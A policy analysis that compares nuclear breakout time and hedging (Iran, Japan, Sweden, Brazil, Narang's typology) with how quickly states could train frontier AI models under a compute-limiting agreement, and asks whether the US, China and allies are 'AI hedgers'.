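By late February 2026 inspectors had been back at least once to every undamaged site in Iran that contained nuclear material, and they inspected the Bushehr power station again in June. These visits tell them little about breakout time, because the 60 per cent uranium and the centrifuges were elsewhere. Iran argues that discussions about monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused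 it of "stonewalling" at the IAEA's board meeting on 19 November (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

The agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. Iran's estimated breakout time was already shorter than that before the strikes, though near-daily inspections partly compensated, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency now says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material, which reflects missing evidence and is not an accusation.

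A single figure for Iran's breakout time in late 2026 would therefore be mostly guesswork. If Iran can reach the 60 per cent uranium and has a working plant that nobody has found, it might need only weeks. If the material is buried, or no plant works, it would first have to dig or build, which could take many months or longer. The strikes probably lengthened the expected time and made it much harder to estimate.

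### How long a training run takes

For AI, the calculation most like breakout time is the length of a training run. It is also a quantity of work divided by a rate:

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *s* × *f*)

Here *C* is the number of operations the run requires, *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the maximum speed of each chip, and *f* is utilization, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. Utilization is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

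Suppose a state controls 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent utilization, close to what Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1. The chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large training runs, estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The state's chips would need about 145 days to do the same work. With 200,000 chips, or chips twice as fast, it would take about 72 days if utilization didn't fall.

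The result is very different if the end point is a breach of an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations for any training run. The same chips would reach that in about seven hours, so inspectors would have to watch almost continuously to catch the run before it broke the rule. But a run of that size is only one five-hundredth of Grok 4's, so the state would have gained little by the time it crossed the ceiling. If the danger comes from a much larger run, inspectors might have weeks or months to notice the violation.

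The number of chips outside inspectors' sight matters as much as the number of centrifuges outside their sight. MIRI's draft would allow groups of up to about 16 powerful chips outside monitored facilities. At the same speed and utilization, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

### How quickly better methods shorten it

The number of operations needed for a given capability, *C*, falls as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, matching Grok 4 after two years would take one-ninth as many operations, and the 145-day run would take about 16 days on the same chips.

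Threefold is close to the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, whose plausible range corresponds to a gain of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in January 2025. In a quick analysis in December 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI suggested that the compute needed to match an existing model might be falling by as much as 60-fold a year, but he warned that his analysis could contain major mistakes. His figure is for catching up with capabilities that someone has already reached, rather than for progress at the frontier, so it probably includes the benefit of training on the outputs of better models.

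| Annual efficiency gain | Where the figure comes from | The 145-day run after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Slow end of Ho and colleagues' range | 80 days | 44 days |
| 3-fold | Close to their central estimate | 48 days | 16 days |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 36 days | 9 days |
| 5.3-fold | Fast end of Ho and colleagues' range | 27 days | 5 days |
| 60-fold | Scher's tentative estimate for catching up | 2.4 days | 1 hour |

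The disagreement is partly about what to measure. In November 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the past decade's improvements separately in small models. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues for 2012 to 2023. They concluded that most of the difference came from improvements whose benefits depend on scale, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A method that saves a lot of compute in a huge run may therefore save little in a small one. If they are right, efficiency gains help a state with a large cluster more than one trying to break out with a few hidden chips, and a single annual rate overstates how fast small runs become dangerous.

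The rate of improvement during an agreement could also be lower than in the past. Many improvements come from experiments that need large amounts of compute, and an agreement might prohibit these experiments as well as the training runs. MIRI's draft restricts such research out of concern that models could keep improving under a ceiling on operations. Finke (2026) likewise assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training compute alone would slow AI development without pausing it, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

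### What the calculation leaves out

The 145 days correspond to the time needed to make fissile material. Like the shortest estimates for Iran, they leave out much of the work before and after the main step.

Before a run begins, a team has to collect and filter data, choose a design, and test it on smaller models. Companies spend a lot on this preparation. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a minority of that went to the final training runs of released models. A state whose companies already train models for commercial reasons may have done most of the preparation before it decides to break out. A state starting from nothing would need much longer than the formula implies.

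Later training adds time too. The estimate for Grok 4 includes operations from this stage, but applying 40 per cent utilization to all of them is probably optimistic. When a model learns by attempting tasks, the chips spend much of their time generating answers one token at a time, and they sometimes sit idle while a program finishes running. Testing and fixing the model then take more time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent much of the interval making the model safer for the public, and a government might skip that work to save time if it wanted to use the model only in its own laboratories.

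Runs can also fail. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had completed at least two large runs for its next major model, each lasting months, and was disappointed with the results each time. One failed run would roughly double the 145 days. The formula gives the time for a run that goes as planned, much as nuclear estimates are based on centrifuges that keep working.

Construction adds to breakout time for a state that doesn't already have the chips in place. Finke, citing Epoch AI, gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a data centre of about one gigawatt. The fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months. These facilities are at different stages and may differ in size, so the two figures aren't a range for the same project. Finke uses the four-month figure to recommend requiring four months' notice from a state withdrawing from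 an AI agreement. He worries that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, and he wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. But construction adds no time for a state that already has 100,000 chips. After two years of threefold gains, it could complete seven runs matching Grok 4 within the notice period.

A state could skip nearly all of this by stealing the weights of a model that already has the capability it wants. Its breakout time would then depend mainly on how long the theft took to plan, which could be years.

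Open weights more often give a state a head start than a finished product. If the state can continue training a downloaded model, *C* covers only the remaining operations. A new model trained to MIRI's ceiling would save at most seven hours of the 145 days, a much smaller head start than reactor-grade uranium gives a bomb programme. An existing model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations could in principle save 80 per cent of the run. Continued training rarely saves the full amount, but the comparison suggests that models trained before an agreement could matter more for breakout than any that members train legally under it.

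### Catching up with a rival that has paused

A government may care more about how long a rival needs to overtake it than about how long the rival needs to reach a fixed capability. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates the time to overtake when a leading country stops developing AI and a follower continues. The working paper has not been peer-reviewed.

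In his model, the follower closes the gap in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount each month, *a*. It also learns from the leader through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, *d*. If the gap is *G*, the follower therefore closes *a* + *d* × *G* a month. Diffusion is fast at first, when there is plenty to learn, and slows as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy. The time until the gap reaches zero is

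*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*

where ln is the natural logarithm and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion initially contributes 3.9 times as much as own research, and closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month, *T*\* is ln(4.9) / 0.132, or about 12 months. The same follower would be only six months behind while both countries were advancing. The catch-up takes twice as long as that lag because the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own efforts.

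The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are inputs to the model. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to the amount of diffusion they imply. He calls the calibration illustrative. Nobody has measured *d* for the United States and China, and the catch-up time is sensitive to it. If the follower were six months behind but learned nothing from the leader, it would catch up in six months, because it would already have been keeping pace through its own research.

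His more interesting result is that the follower's catch-up time shrinks the longer both countries pause. Their capabilities stay fixed, so the visible gap doesn't change, but he assumes that both keep adding chips. Total compute doubles every six months, which he assumes doubles research speed only once a year because of diminishing returns. A follower that secretly resumes work after a year would therefore do its own research twice as fast as at the start. In the simple formula, doubling *a* halves *u*, and catch-up time falls from 12 months to about 8.2. A second year cuts it to about 5.1. Gan's full model, in which research also accelerates during the catch-up, gives 8.61 months after a one-year pause and 5.74 after two years.

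This shortens the response window, because the leader has to detect the secret programme and restart its own before the follower catches up. In Gan's example, inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would leave the leader two months to spare if the cheating began at the start of the pause. If it began a year into the pause, they would find it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader. A detection standard that was fast enough when the countries signed the agreement could therefore become too slow, even if everyone had complied until then. Gan then asks when each country would still find it worthwhile to comply.

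Being overtaken might not be decisive, however. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower overtakes a leader that pauses for a full 36 months, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts. Once the follower is ahead, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research is much slower. Gan's 5.74 months are therefore a serious deadline only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to launch a cyberattack or sabotage its rival's programme. That seems plausible, but it is an assumption of the model.

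The direction of the result is more reliable than the numbers. If countries keep adding chips during a pause, and chips speed up research, a later breakout will be faster. Freezing the stock of chips would remove this cause, though better methods could still shorten breakout time if research on them continued. The 2015 Iran deal addressed the same problem by capping centrifuges as well as banning high enrichment. A ban on large training runs that let each side keep buying chips would be more like a deal that let Iran keep installing centrifuges as long as it left them switched off.

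## What makes a latent state a hedger

Two states can have the same breakout time for different reasons. One may have built an enrichment plant to supply its reactors, and the other so that it could make a bomb if its region became more dangerous. Only the second is hedging. Other governments need to know which they are dealing with, since an offer of cheap reactor fuel might persuade the first state to close its plant but probably not the second.

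The usual definition of hedging comes from Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002). Levite wanted to explain why dozens of states had not acquired nuclear weapons, as forecasters in the 1960s had feared they would. Part of his answer was that many governments had settled on a policy between pursuing the bomb and giving it up. A hedging state keeps, or at least appears to keep, a realistic option to build nuclear weapons with its own technology within a few weeks to a few years.

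Leaving aside states that only pretend to have the option, a state is a hedger if it has the capacity to build a nuclear weapon, does not use it to do so, keeps it on purpose, and would build a weapon if circumstances changed in some way. South Korea currently lacks the capacity because it has no enrichment plant, though many of its politicians openly call for "nuclear latency". A state that has decided to build a bomb and is delayed only by broken centrifuges isn't hedging either, because it isn't holding back.

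Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, treat the "nuclear threshold" as the most advanced form of hedging. A threshold state could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. Once a state has made the fissile cores and other components, they think it has arguably passed the threshold, even if it leaves them unassembled. Pakistan reportedly kept its cores, warheads and missiles apart in the early 1990s, but it could have put a bomb together in hours or days, so it was too far along to be called a hedger.

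### Hedging, by-product latency and secrecy

Levite and Dalton use "latency" only for capacity that a state accumulates without planning a weapons option. Pilat, in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, uses it as Sagan does, for the capacity itself, whether or not the state planned such an option. The unplanned kind is then by-product latency. The Netherlands has this kind because it hosts a large commercial enrichment plant that nobody seriously suspects the Dutch government of keeping for a bomb.

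By-product latency can turn into hedging without any new construction. A government may inherit a plant that its predecessors built to make fuel, find that it loses money, and keep it open to preserve the option of building weapons. The plant would look the same to an inspector before and after that decision.

Hedging also differs from opacity, the scholars' term for secrecy about an existing arsenal such as Israel's. It differs from secretly building a first bomb because a hedger has not decided to build one and can do much of its work openly under IAEA inspection. In the early stages, a hedger and a state with a secret bomb program may be hard to tell apart, because both have the plants and deny wanting a weapon.

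International relations scholars also use "hedging" for a smaller state that avoids a firm choice between great powers. Such a state might trade heavily with China while cooperating militarily with the United States. A state can hedge in one sense without hedging in the other. Many specialists call Japan a nuclear hedger, for example, though it is one of America's closest allies.

### Narang's typology

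The most developed account of when states hedge comes from the political scientist Vipin Narang. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) asks how, rather than why, states pursue the bomb, and identifies four strategies: hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit. He divides hedging into three kinds, which makes six strategies in all. According to Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of Narang's later book *Seeking the Bomb*, a short series of questions about a state's situation leads to one of the six.

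| Strategy | When Narang expects it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hedging | The state faces no acute threat | Argentina, Brazil |
| Insurance hedging | It faces an acute threat, but a great power has formally promised to protect it | Japan, West Germany |
| Hard hedging | It faces a threat without a protector, and has no domestic consensus for a bomb | Sweden, Switzerland |
| Sprinting | It faces a threat without a protector, has a consensus, and is too strong for others to stop | United States, Soviet Union, China |
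| Sheltered pursuit | It has a consensus and others could stop it, but a great power finds it useful and tolerates the programme | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Hiding | It has a consensus, others could stop it, and no great power will shelter it | South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Syria |

A technical hedger develops the capacity to build a nuclear weapon but has no present need for one. An insurance hedger shortens the time it would need to build one in case its protector abandons it. A hard hedger wants the option badly enough to work on it, but its politicians cannot agree to build a weapon. The three pursuing strategies begin after a government has decided to build. In two of these, a sprinter builds as fast as it can and a sheltered pursuer tries to finish before its patron loses interest.

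According to Switzer (2024), Narang finds in *Seeking The Bomb* that of the ten states that tried to build a bomb in secret, only South Africa succeeded. This helps explain why a vulnerable government might prefer to hedge. The NPT also doesn't define what it means to "manufacture" a weapon, so a state can come quite close to building one without clearly breaking the treaty.

States also change strategy. Thompson (2021), in *An Analysis of Nuclear Acquisition Theory Hedging Strategies*, notes that Narang's 2017 article identifies 47 strategies among only 29 countries. In Narang's view, given in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Iran moved from hiding to hard hedging under the 2015 nuclear deal, a shift he considers rare.

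Narang says his model correctly predicts more than 85 per cent of the historical cases. That is a good fit, but to past cases that he classified himself, and Switzer considers the theory a useful heuristic rather than a testable model. Switzer also objects that a signed treaty matters less than whether the state believes its protector will honour it. The French case seems to support him. France had a formal American guarantee through NATO and built its own bomb anyway, and Charles de Gaulle argued that no American president would sacrifice an American city to save Paris. But the model becomes harder to apply if belief is what counts, because outsiders can read a treaty much more easily than they can measure a state's trust in its protector.

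### Evidence of intention

Nearly every activity that a weapons option requires has another possible explanation. Levite (2014) mentions conventional military projects, peaceful nuclear work, scientific research and non-weapons military uses of nuclear technology. Researchers therefore look for documents, fuel-cycle choices that make no economic sense, work specific to weapons, and revealing statements by officials.

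In 1969 a planning committee in Japan's Foreign Ministry wrote that Japan should not have nuclear weapons for the time being, but should always keep the economic and technical potential to make them. A newspaper revealed the paper in 1994, and the ministry released it in 2010. It is close to a textbook statement of hedging, although it was a planning paper and not a cabinet decision. A separate internal study of 1968–70 concluded that Japan could build a bomb but would gain little security from it.

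Japan's fuel-cycle choices are weaker evidence of hedging. Japan has spent heavily on reprocessing, which costs more than buying fresh uranium and storing the spent fuel. But it imports almost all its energy, and its planners long hoped that recycled plutonium would reduce this dependence. The prefecture that hosts the reprocessing plant could also demand that utilities take back their spent fuel if the government abandoned the project. Either reason could explain the spending even if Japan had no interest in a bomb.

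Satoshi Morimoto, Japan's defence minister in 2012, described the civilian nuclear programme as a "latent deterrent". Narang finds that Japanese leaders mention the possibility of a bomb whenever their security worsens, and that Washington then repeats its promise to protect Japan. This fits insurance hedging well, but it would also fit a government that had no intention of building a bomb and had learned that mentioning one prompts Washington to renew that promise. Levite used Japan as his leading example of hedging in 2002, yet in 2026 he and Dalton see little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option. Japan is probably a hedger, but the case depends a lot on old papers and officials' statements.

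The evidence is stronger for Sweden because it includes work on weapons. In the 1950s the Swedish armed forces wanted a bomb, and the country planned reactors that could run on its own uranium and produce plutonium. The governing Social Democrats were divided. In 1958 the government refused to fund the design of a weapon but expanded research on protection against nuclear attack, through which the defence laboratory learned much of the same physics. Ministers called this keeping their "freedom of action". Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and gave up the option. Sweden fits the definition well if a still incomplete capacity counts, but the line between hedging and pursuit is blurry here. Switzer describes Sweden as a hard hedger and, in the same paragraph, as pursuing nuclear weapons until the late 1960s.

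Brazil is harder to classify. Its navy ran an enrichment programme, officially to fuel nuclear submarines, which was a plausible reason. The country also prepared two shafts for nuclear explosions but sealed them in 1990 without using them. Few civilian projects need such a shaft, though the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone did allow peaceful nuclear explosions. Levite and Dalton presume the shafts were meant for a peaceful one.

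The shafts fit poorly with Narang's category of technical hedging. In *How Nations Go Nuclear*, a 2018 interview with Narang, Shellenberger summarizes technical hedgers as states that do no weapons work and where only fringe figures discuss a bomb. Brazil faced mild security threats, as technical hedgers do, but for a time it behaved in some ways like a hard hedger. Enrichment continued after 1990, but there is much less evidence of a weapons purpose from then on. Brazil is therefore a reasonable case of hedging in the 1980s but a doubtful one today.

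Every kind of evidence exists for Iran except a public document recording a decision to hedge. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had run a secret weapons programme and halted it in 2003. Levite and Dalton see no plausible civilian purpose for its later stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared a bomb to a car and said that Iran had made the gearbox and the engine. Dalton and Levite (2024) found in *Iran's Nuclear Threshold Challenge* that Iranian officials were already talking and acting as if they had a threshold capability.

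This evidence makes by-product latency very unlikely, but it doesn't show that Iran was hedging rather than slowly pursuing a bomb, because a state pursuing a bomb would also do weapons research. The best evidence of restraint was the repeated American assessment that Iran's leaders had not decided to build a weapon, but outsiders cannot check the secret intelligence behind it. Iran had also named some conditions for going further. It threatened several times to leave the NPT, as a Washington Institute monograph notes, and in 2024 an adviser to the supreme leader said that Iran would change its nuclear doctrine if its existence were threatened. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 arguably met that condition, but they also destroyed much of Iran's nuclear capacity, so the absence of an Iranian bomb since then is poor evidence that the threat was a bluff.

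Since each kind of evidence can mislead, most specialists combine them. Bowen, Esfandiary and Moran (2016), in *The Nature of Nuclear Hedging*, look at a state's technical development, its diplomacy, and how it describes its nuclear programme. Levite and Dalton start with the two questions that IAEA inspectors ask, whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. They then ask whether the scale of each activity matches its stated purpose, whether the activities together resemble a known route to a bomb, and whether the programme has the normal features of a civilian one, such as safety rules and accident insurance. These questions would easily distinguish Iran from the Netherlands, but they would help less with Japan, whose programme looks thoroughly civilian and might still be a hedge.

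### Applying the label in hindsight

A sceptic could say that "hedging" explains nothing because scholars apply it once they know what happened. On this view, they decide that a latent state was pursuing a bomb if it built one, hedging if it never did, and hedging for a time if it dismantled its plants. Levite (2019) partly supports this objection in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, arguing that intelligence agencies and scholars often saw an intention to build weapons where there was little or none, and that theorists then relied on the resulting lists of suspected states.

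Analysts can also apply the label loosely when making predictions. In the 2018 interview, Narang classed the United Arab Emirates as an insurance hedger. But in 2009 the Emirates had promised the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. By Levite's definition they could hardly be hedging, whatever their leaders hoped for, because they had given up the main means of hedging.

The best reply is that hedging and by-product latency predict different behaviour, which researchers can look for before the outcome is known. A hedger should keep a sensitive plant after the economic case for it has collapsed, and resist generous offers to replace it. Its interest in the plant should grow when a protector looks unreliable. A state with by-product latency should base its decisions about the plant on economics. West Germany, which Narang counts as an insurance hedger, abandoned a large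 reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in 1989, after years of protest, when its utilities found that reprocessing in France would be cheaper. That counts against the hedging interpretation, at least by that date, though Germany kept an enrichment plant.

Thompson's master's thesis tries to make Narang's categories less dependent on hindsight by classifying states from public data on alliances and military disputes. Anyone can repeat the classification, but it tests whether a state was in the situation where Narang expects hedging, not whether its government chose to hedge. Shaw points out that Narang's own cases are all states that seriously considered a bomb, so they cannot show how many states in similar situations never did.

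No test will work perfectly if the government itself is undecided. Levite and Dalton suggest that one attraction of the threshold is that leaders can satisfy both supporters and opponents of a bomb while putting off the choice. Sweden's Social Democrats did roughly this for a decade. If asked in 1960 what would make Sweden build a weapon, they would probably have given several answers, all of which could have been sincere.

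## Whether states with large compute and talent are AI hedgers

A nuclear hedger could build a weapon, holds back, keeps the capacity on purpose, and would build if circumstances changed in some way. Replace the weapon with a frontier model, or with a model that an agreement forbids, and calling a state an AI hedger means claiming that:

1. the state could produce the model quickly;
2. it is refraining from doing so;
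3. it keeps the capacity at least partly to preserve that option; and
4. it would use the option under conditions that people can foresee.

All four have to be true of the same model. Many states could quickly train a fairly good model and are not training the best one, but that doesn't make them hedgers with respect to either model.

### The United States and China today

Companies in the United States and China are training models at or near the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have backed some form of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved unpredictably, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to agree to one, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Since neither state is refraining from frontier development, neither is hedging. They look more like Narang's sprinters, a category that included both countries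 in the nuclear case.

Their stated aims fit this. The Trump administration titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". In September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. In Shenzhen two months later, he opposed any global rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

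China's government set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A government can want these safeguards and still want the best models, and neither government has named a capability it intends to stop short of.

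How quickly China could match the best American models depends on how far behind it is. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

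*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then measured DeepSeek's lag by checking when American models had reached the same level. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because it chose its tests in advance and some were not public. However, CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the comparison.

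Other measures show a much smaller gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3 per cent gap in October on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. But gaps in scores shrink when a test is too easy to separate the leading models. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 per cent on one mathematics contest and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

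A single impressive release can also mislead. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it was ninth by mid-September. Even in July it was well behind the best American models on cyberattacks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

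By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American one scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Washington restricts rented chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. Six to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag between released models. The true American lead is probably longer, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

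China's speed also depends partly on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* draws on estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, recovers perhaps 6.5 of those months. The remaining lead is close to the lag that testers measure, but the distillation figure comes from a few experiments, and several Chinese labs deny relying on distillation. If the estimate is roughly right, China could match a released American model quite quickly but would need about twice as long to match one it couldn't learn from.

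### The first day of a restraint agreement

If the two countries agreed to cap the compute used in any training run, as Finke assumes in his study of how such agreements might end, both would be latent from the first day, whatever they had intended when they bought the chips. They would be refraining for as long as they complied. Because their engineers would already have trained frontier models, they would resemble Japan less than South Africa, which dismantled its bombs around 1990 but kept its highly enriched uranium.

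The United States and China would not be equally latent. If the labs in each country could pool all their compute for one run, a run that took the American labs a week would take the Chinese labs about 16 weeks. No country could pool all its compute, and better methods could make up some of the difference, but the two countries' breakout times could still differ greatly.

Whether they would also be hedgers depends on why they kept the capacity. Chips that serve paying customers are by-product latency, like the Dutch enrichment plant. But the agreement could give governments and companies another reason to keep the chips. Finke expects most such agreements to be temporary, with the limit rising in stages as the risks come under control. He warns that developers who are confident the agreement will lapse on a fixed date could spend the time until then preparing to expand. By the four claims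 above, a state that encouraged this would be a hedger, even if it never intended to train a model illegally.

This problem does not arise for the nuclear definition, because the NPT sets no date after which its members may build bombs. For AI, it seems better to ask whether a government keeps the capacity in order to exceed the limit while it still applies. Preparing to resume lawfully would not count as hedging. In practice, the two kinds of preparation would look alike, since both involve the same chips and engineers.

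The conditions for resuming might be easier to identify than in the nuclear case. Finke finds such conditions hard to predict, but he thinks one likely ground for withdrawal is that a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. If the members wrote that into the treaty, other governments would know one circumstance in which the members might resume. A right to withdraw doesn't prove an intention to use it, though, since every NPT member has that right and most are not hedging.

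### Who owns the chips, and why they bought them

Hedging is a policy, so someone has to choose it, but companies own most AI capacity. The main Chinese developers are large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claimed in 2025 that all the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, with few or no military links. Outsiders can't easily verify that, but the companies do aim their products mainly at civilian customers. A sceptic could say that neither Washington nor Beijing has a capacity to hedge with, only companies that it might not be able to direct.

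Analysts call Japan a nuclear hedger even though its Rokkasho reprocessing plant belongs to a company owned by the country's electric utilities. In 2016, when competition in the electricity market threatened to make reprocessing unaffordable for the utilities, parliament passed a law requiring them to keep funding it. Governments can also claim private resources for their own use. The American Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, and a 2010 Chinese law lets the state take over civilian resources in an emergency.

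Such laws would secure chips more reliably than they would secure researchers. An American researcher who opposed a secret government training run could resign, and a few resignations from a small team could delay the run by weeks or months. The objection therefore bears more on how quickly a state could act than on whether it could. It is much stronger for countries where the companies are foreign.

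Commercial demand is a more serious problem for the hedging interpretation, because it explains why American companies build data centres without any need for a hedging motive. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to CIW News' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, and they presumably wanted a return. AI companies also have plenty of customers. El Financiero reports that one San Francisco start-up, Polsia, was spending a million dollars a month on AI until it switched most of its work to a Chinese model and cut the bill to $100,000.

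The case is less clear in China, where private investment was only $12.4 billion, though state funds make the comparison unreliable. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks the Chinese industry might not make a profit until 2030. Profit may therefore not explain all of the investment. But the most likely other motives are to compete with the United States and to stop depending on its chips, and a state can have both while training the most capable models it can.

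The test for nuclear hedgers was whether a state kept a sensitive plant after the business case had collapsed. States have not yet faced that test with AI, because demand is still growing. An AI crash might provide one, as would an agreement that left many chips idle. If a government then paid companies to keep large training clusters together when they would rather sell them or rent them out in pieces, that would be fairly good evidence of hedging.

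The third difficulty is that there is no agreed definition of having the capability. The line is blurry in places for nuclear weapons, but a test explosion settles whether a state has one. Even a narrow AI skill comes in degrees. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. On a separate set of 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20. Whether China has a model capable of attacking a company network, or only the latent capacity to build one, would depend on the success rate chosen as the threshold.

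This undermines most claims about hedging today. It would matter less under an agreement, because the parties would have to write down a limit, such as a number of operations, and "latent" would have a clear meaning with respect to that limit. The term would still be as vague as it is now with respect to dangerous AI, since a limit on operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### Allies that fear losing access

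Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany depend heavily on American models and chips, and all five have paid for some capacity of their own. Their position looks like insurance hedging, in which a state prepares in case its protector abandons it.

Japan's official statements come closest to describing a hedging policy. Its AI law of May 2025 gives national security as one reason to keep AI research and development capacity in the country. This resembles the 1969 Foreign Ministry paper about keeping the potential to build a bomb, though the new law is public and contains nothing about holding back. Since 2024, the economy ministry has also subsidized chips for Japanese companies training their own models.

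South Korea has gone further in practice. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national models and asked them to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones. In January 2026 it dropped one of the favourites, Naver Cloud, because its model reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The reuse would have mattered little if the ministry had only wanted a good model, so the decision suggests that it was paying for the ability to build one without foreign help. That is some evidence of the purpose that hedging requires.

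France has Mistral, which already trains and sells its own models. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry agreed to buy its technology on a large scale. Britain's plan of January 2025 called for at least a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030, and for a government unit to give the country a stake in frontier AI. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, and Epoch AI lists its models under both Britain and the United States. Britain therefore has many of the people it would need to build frontier AI, but little authority over their work.

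Germany has one of the best machines, the JUPITER supercomputer, which opened at Jülich in September 2025. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent utilization, it could repeat some well-known training runs in the times below. The capability scores and compute figures come from Epoch AI, and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Capability score | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on JUPITER |
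|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 5 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 80 days |

The frontier has moved well past all four. Germany would also have to take the machine away from the climate scientists and physicists who use it. The table leaves out the experiments and expertise behind each run, which can matter a lot, as suggested by GPT-5 scoring higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. But Germany would still have enough compute to train a useful model.

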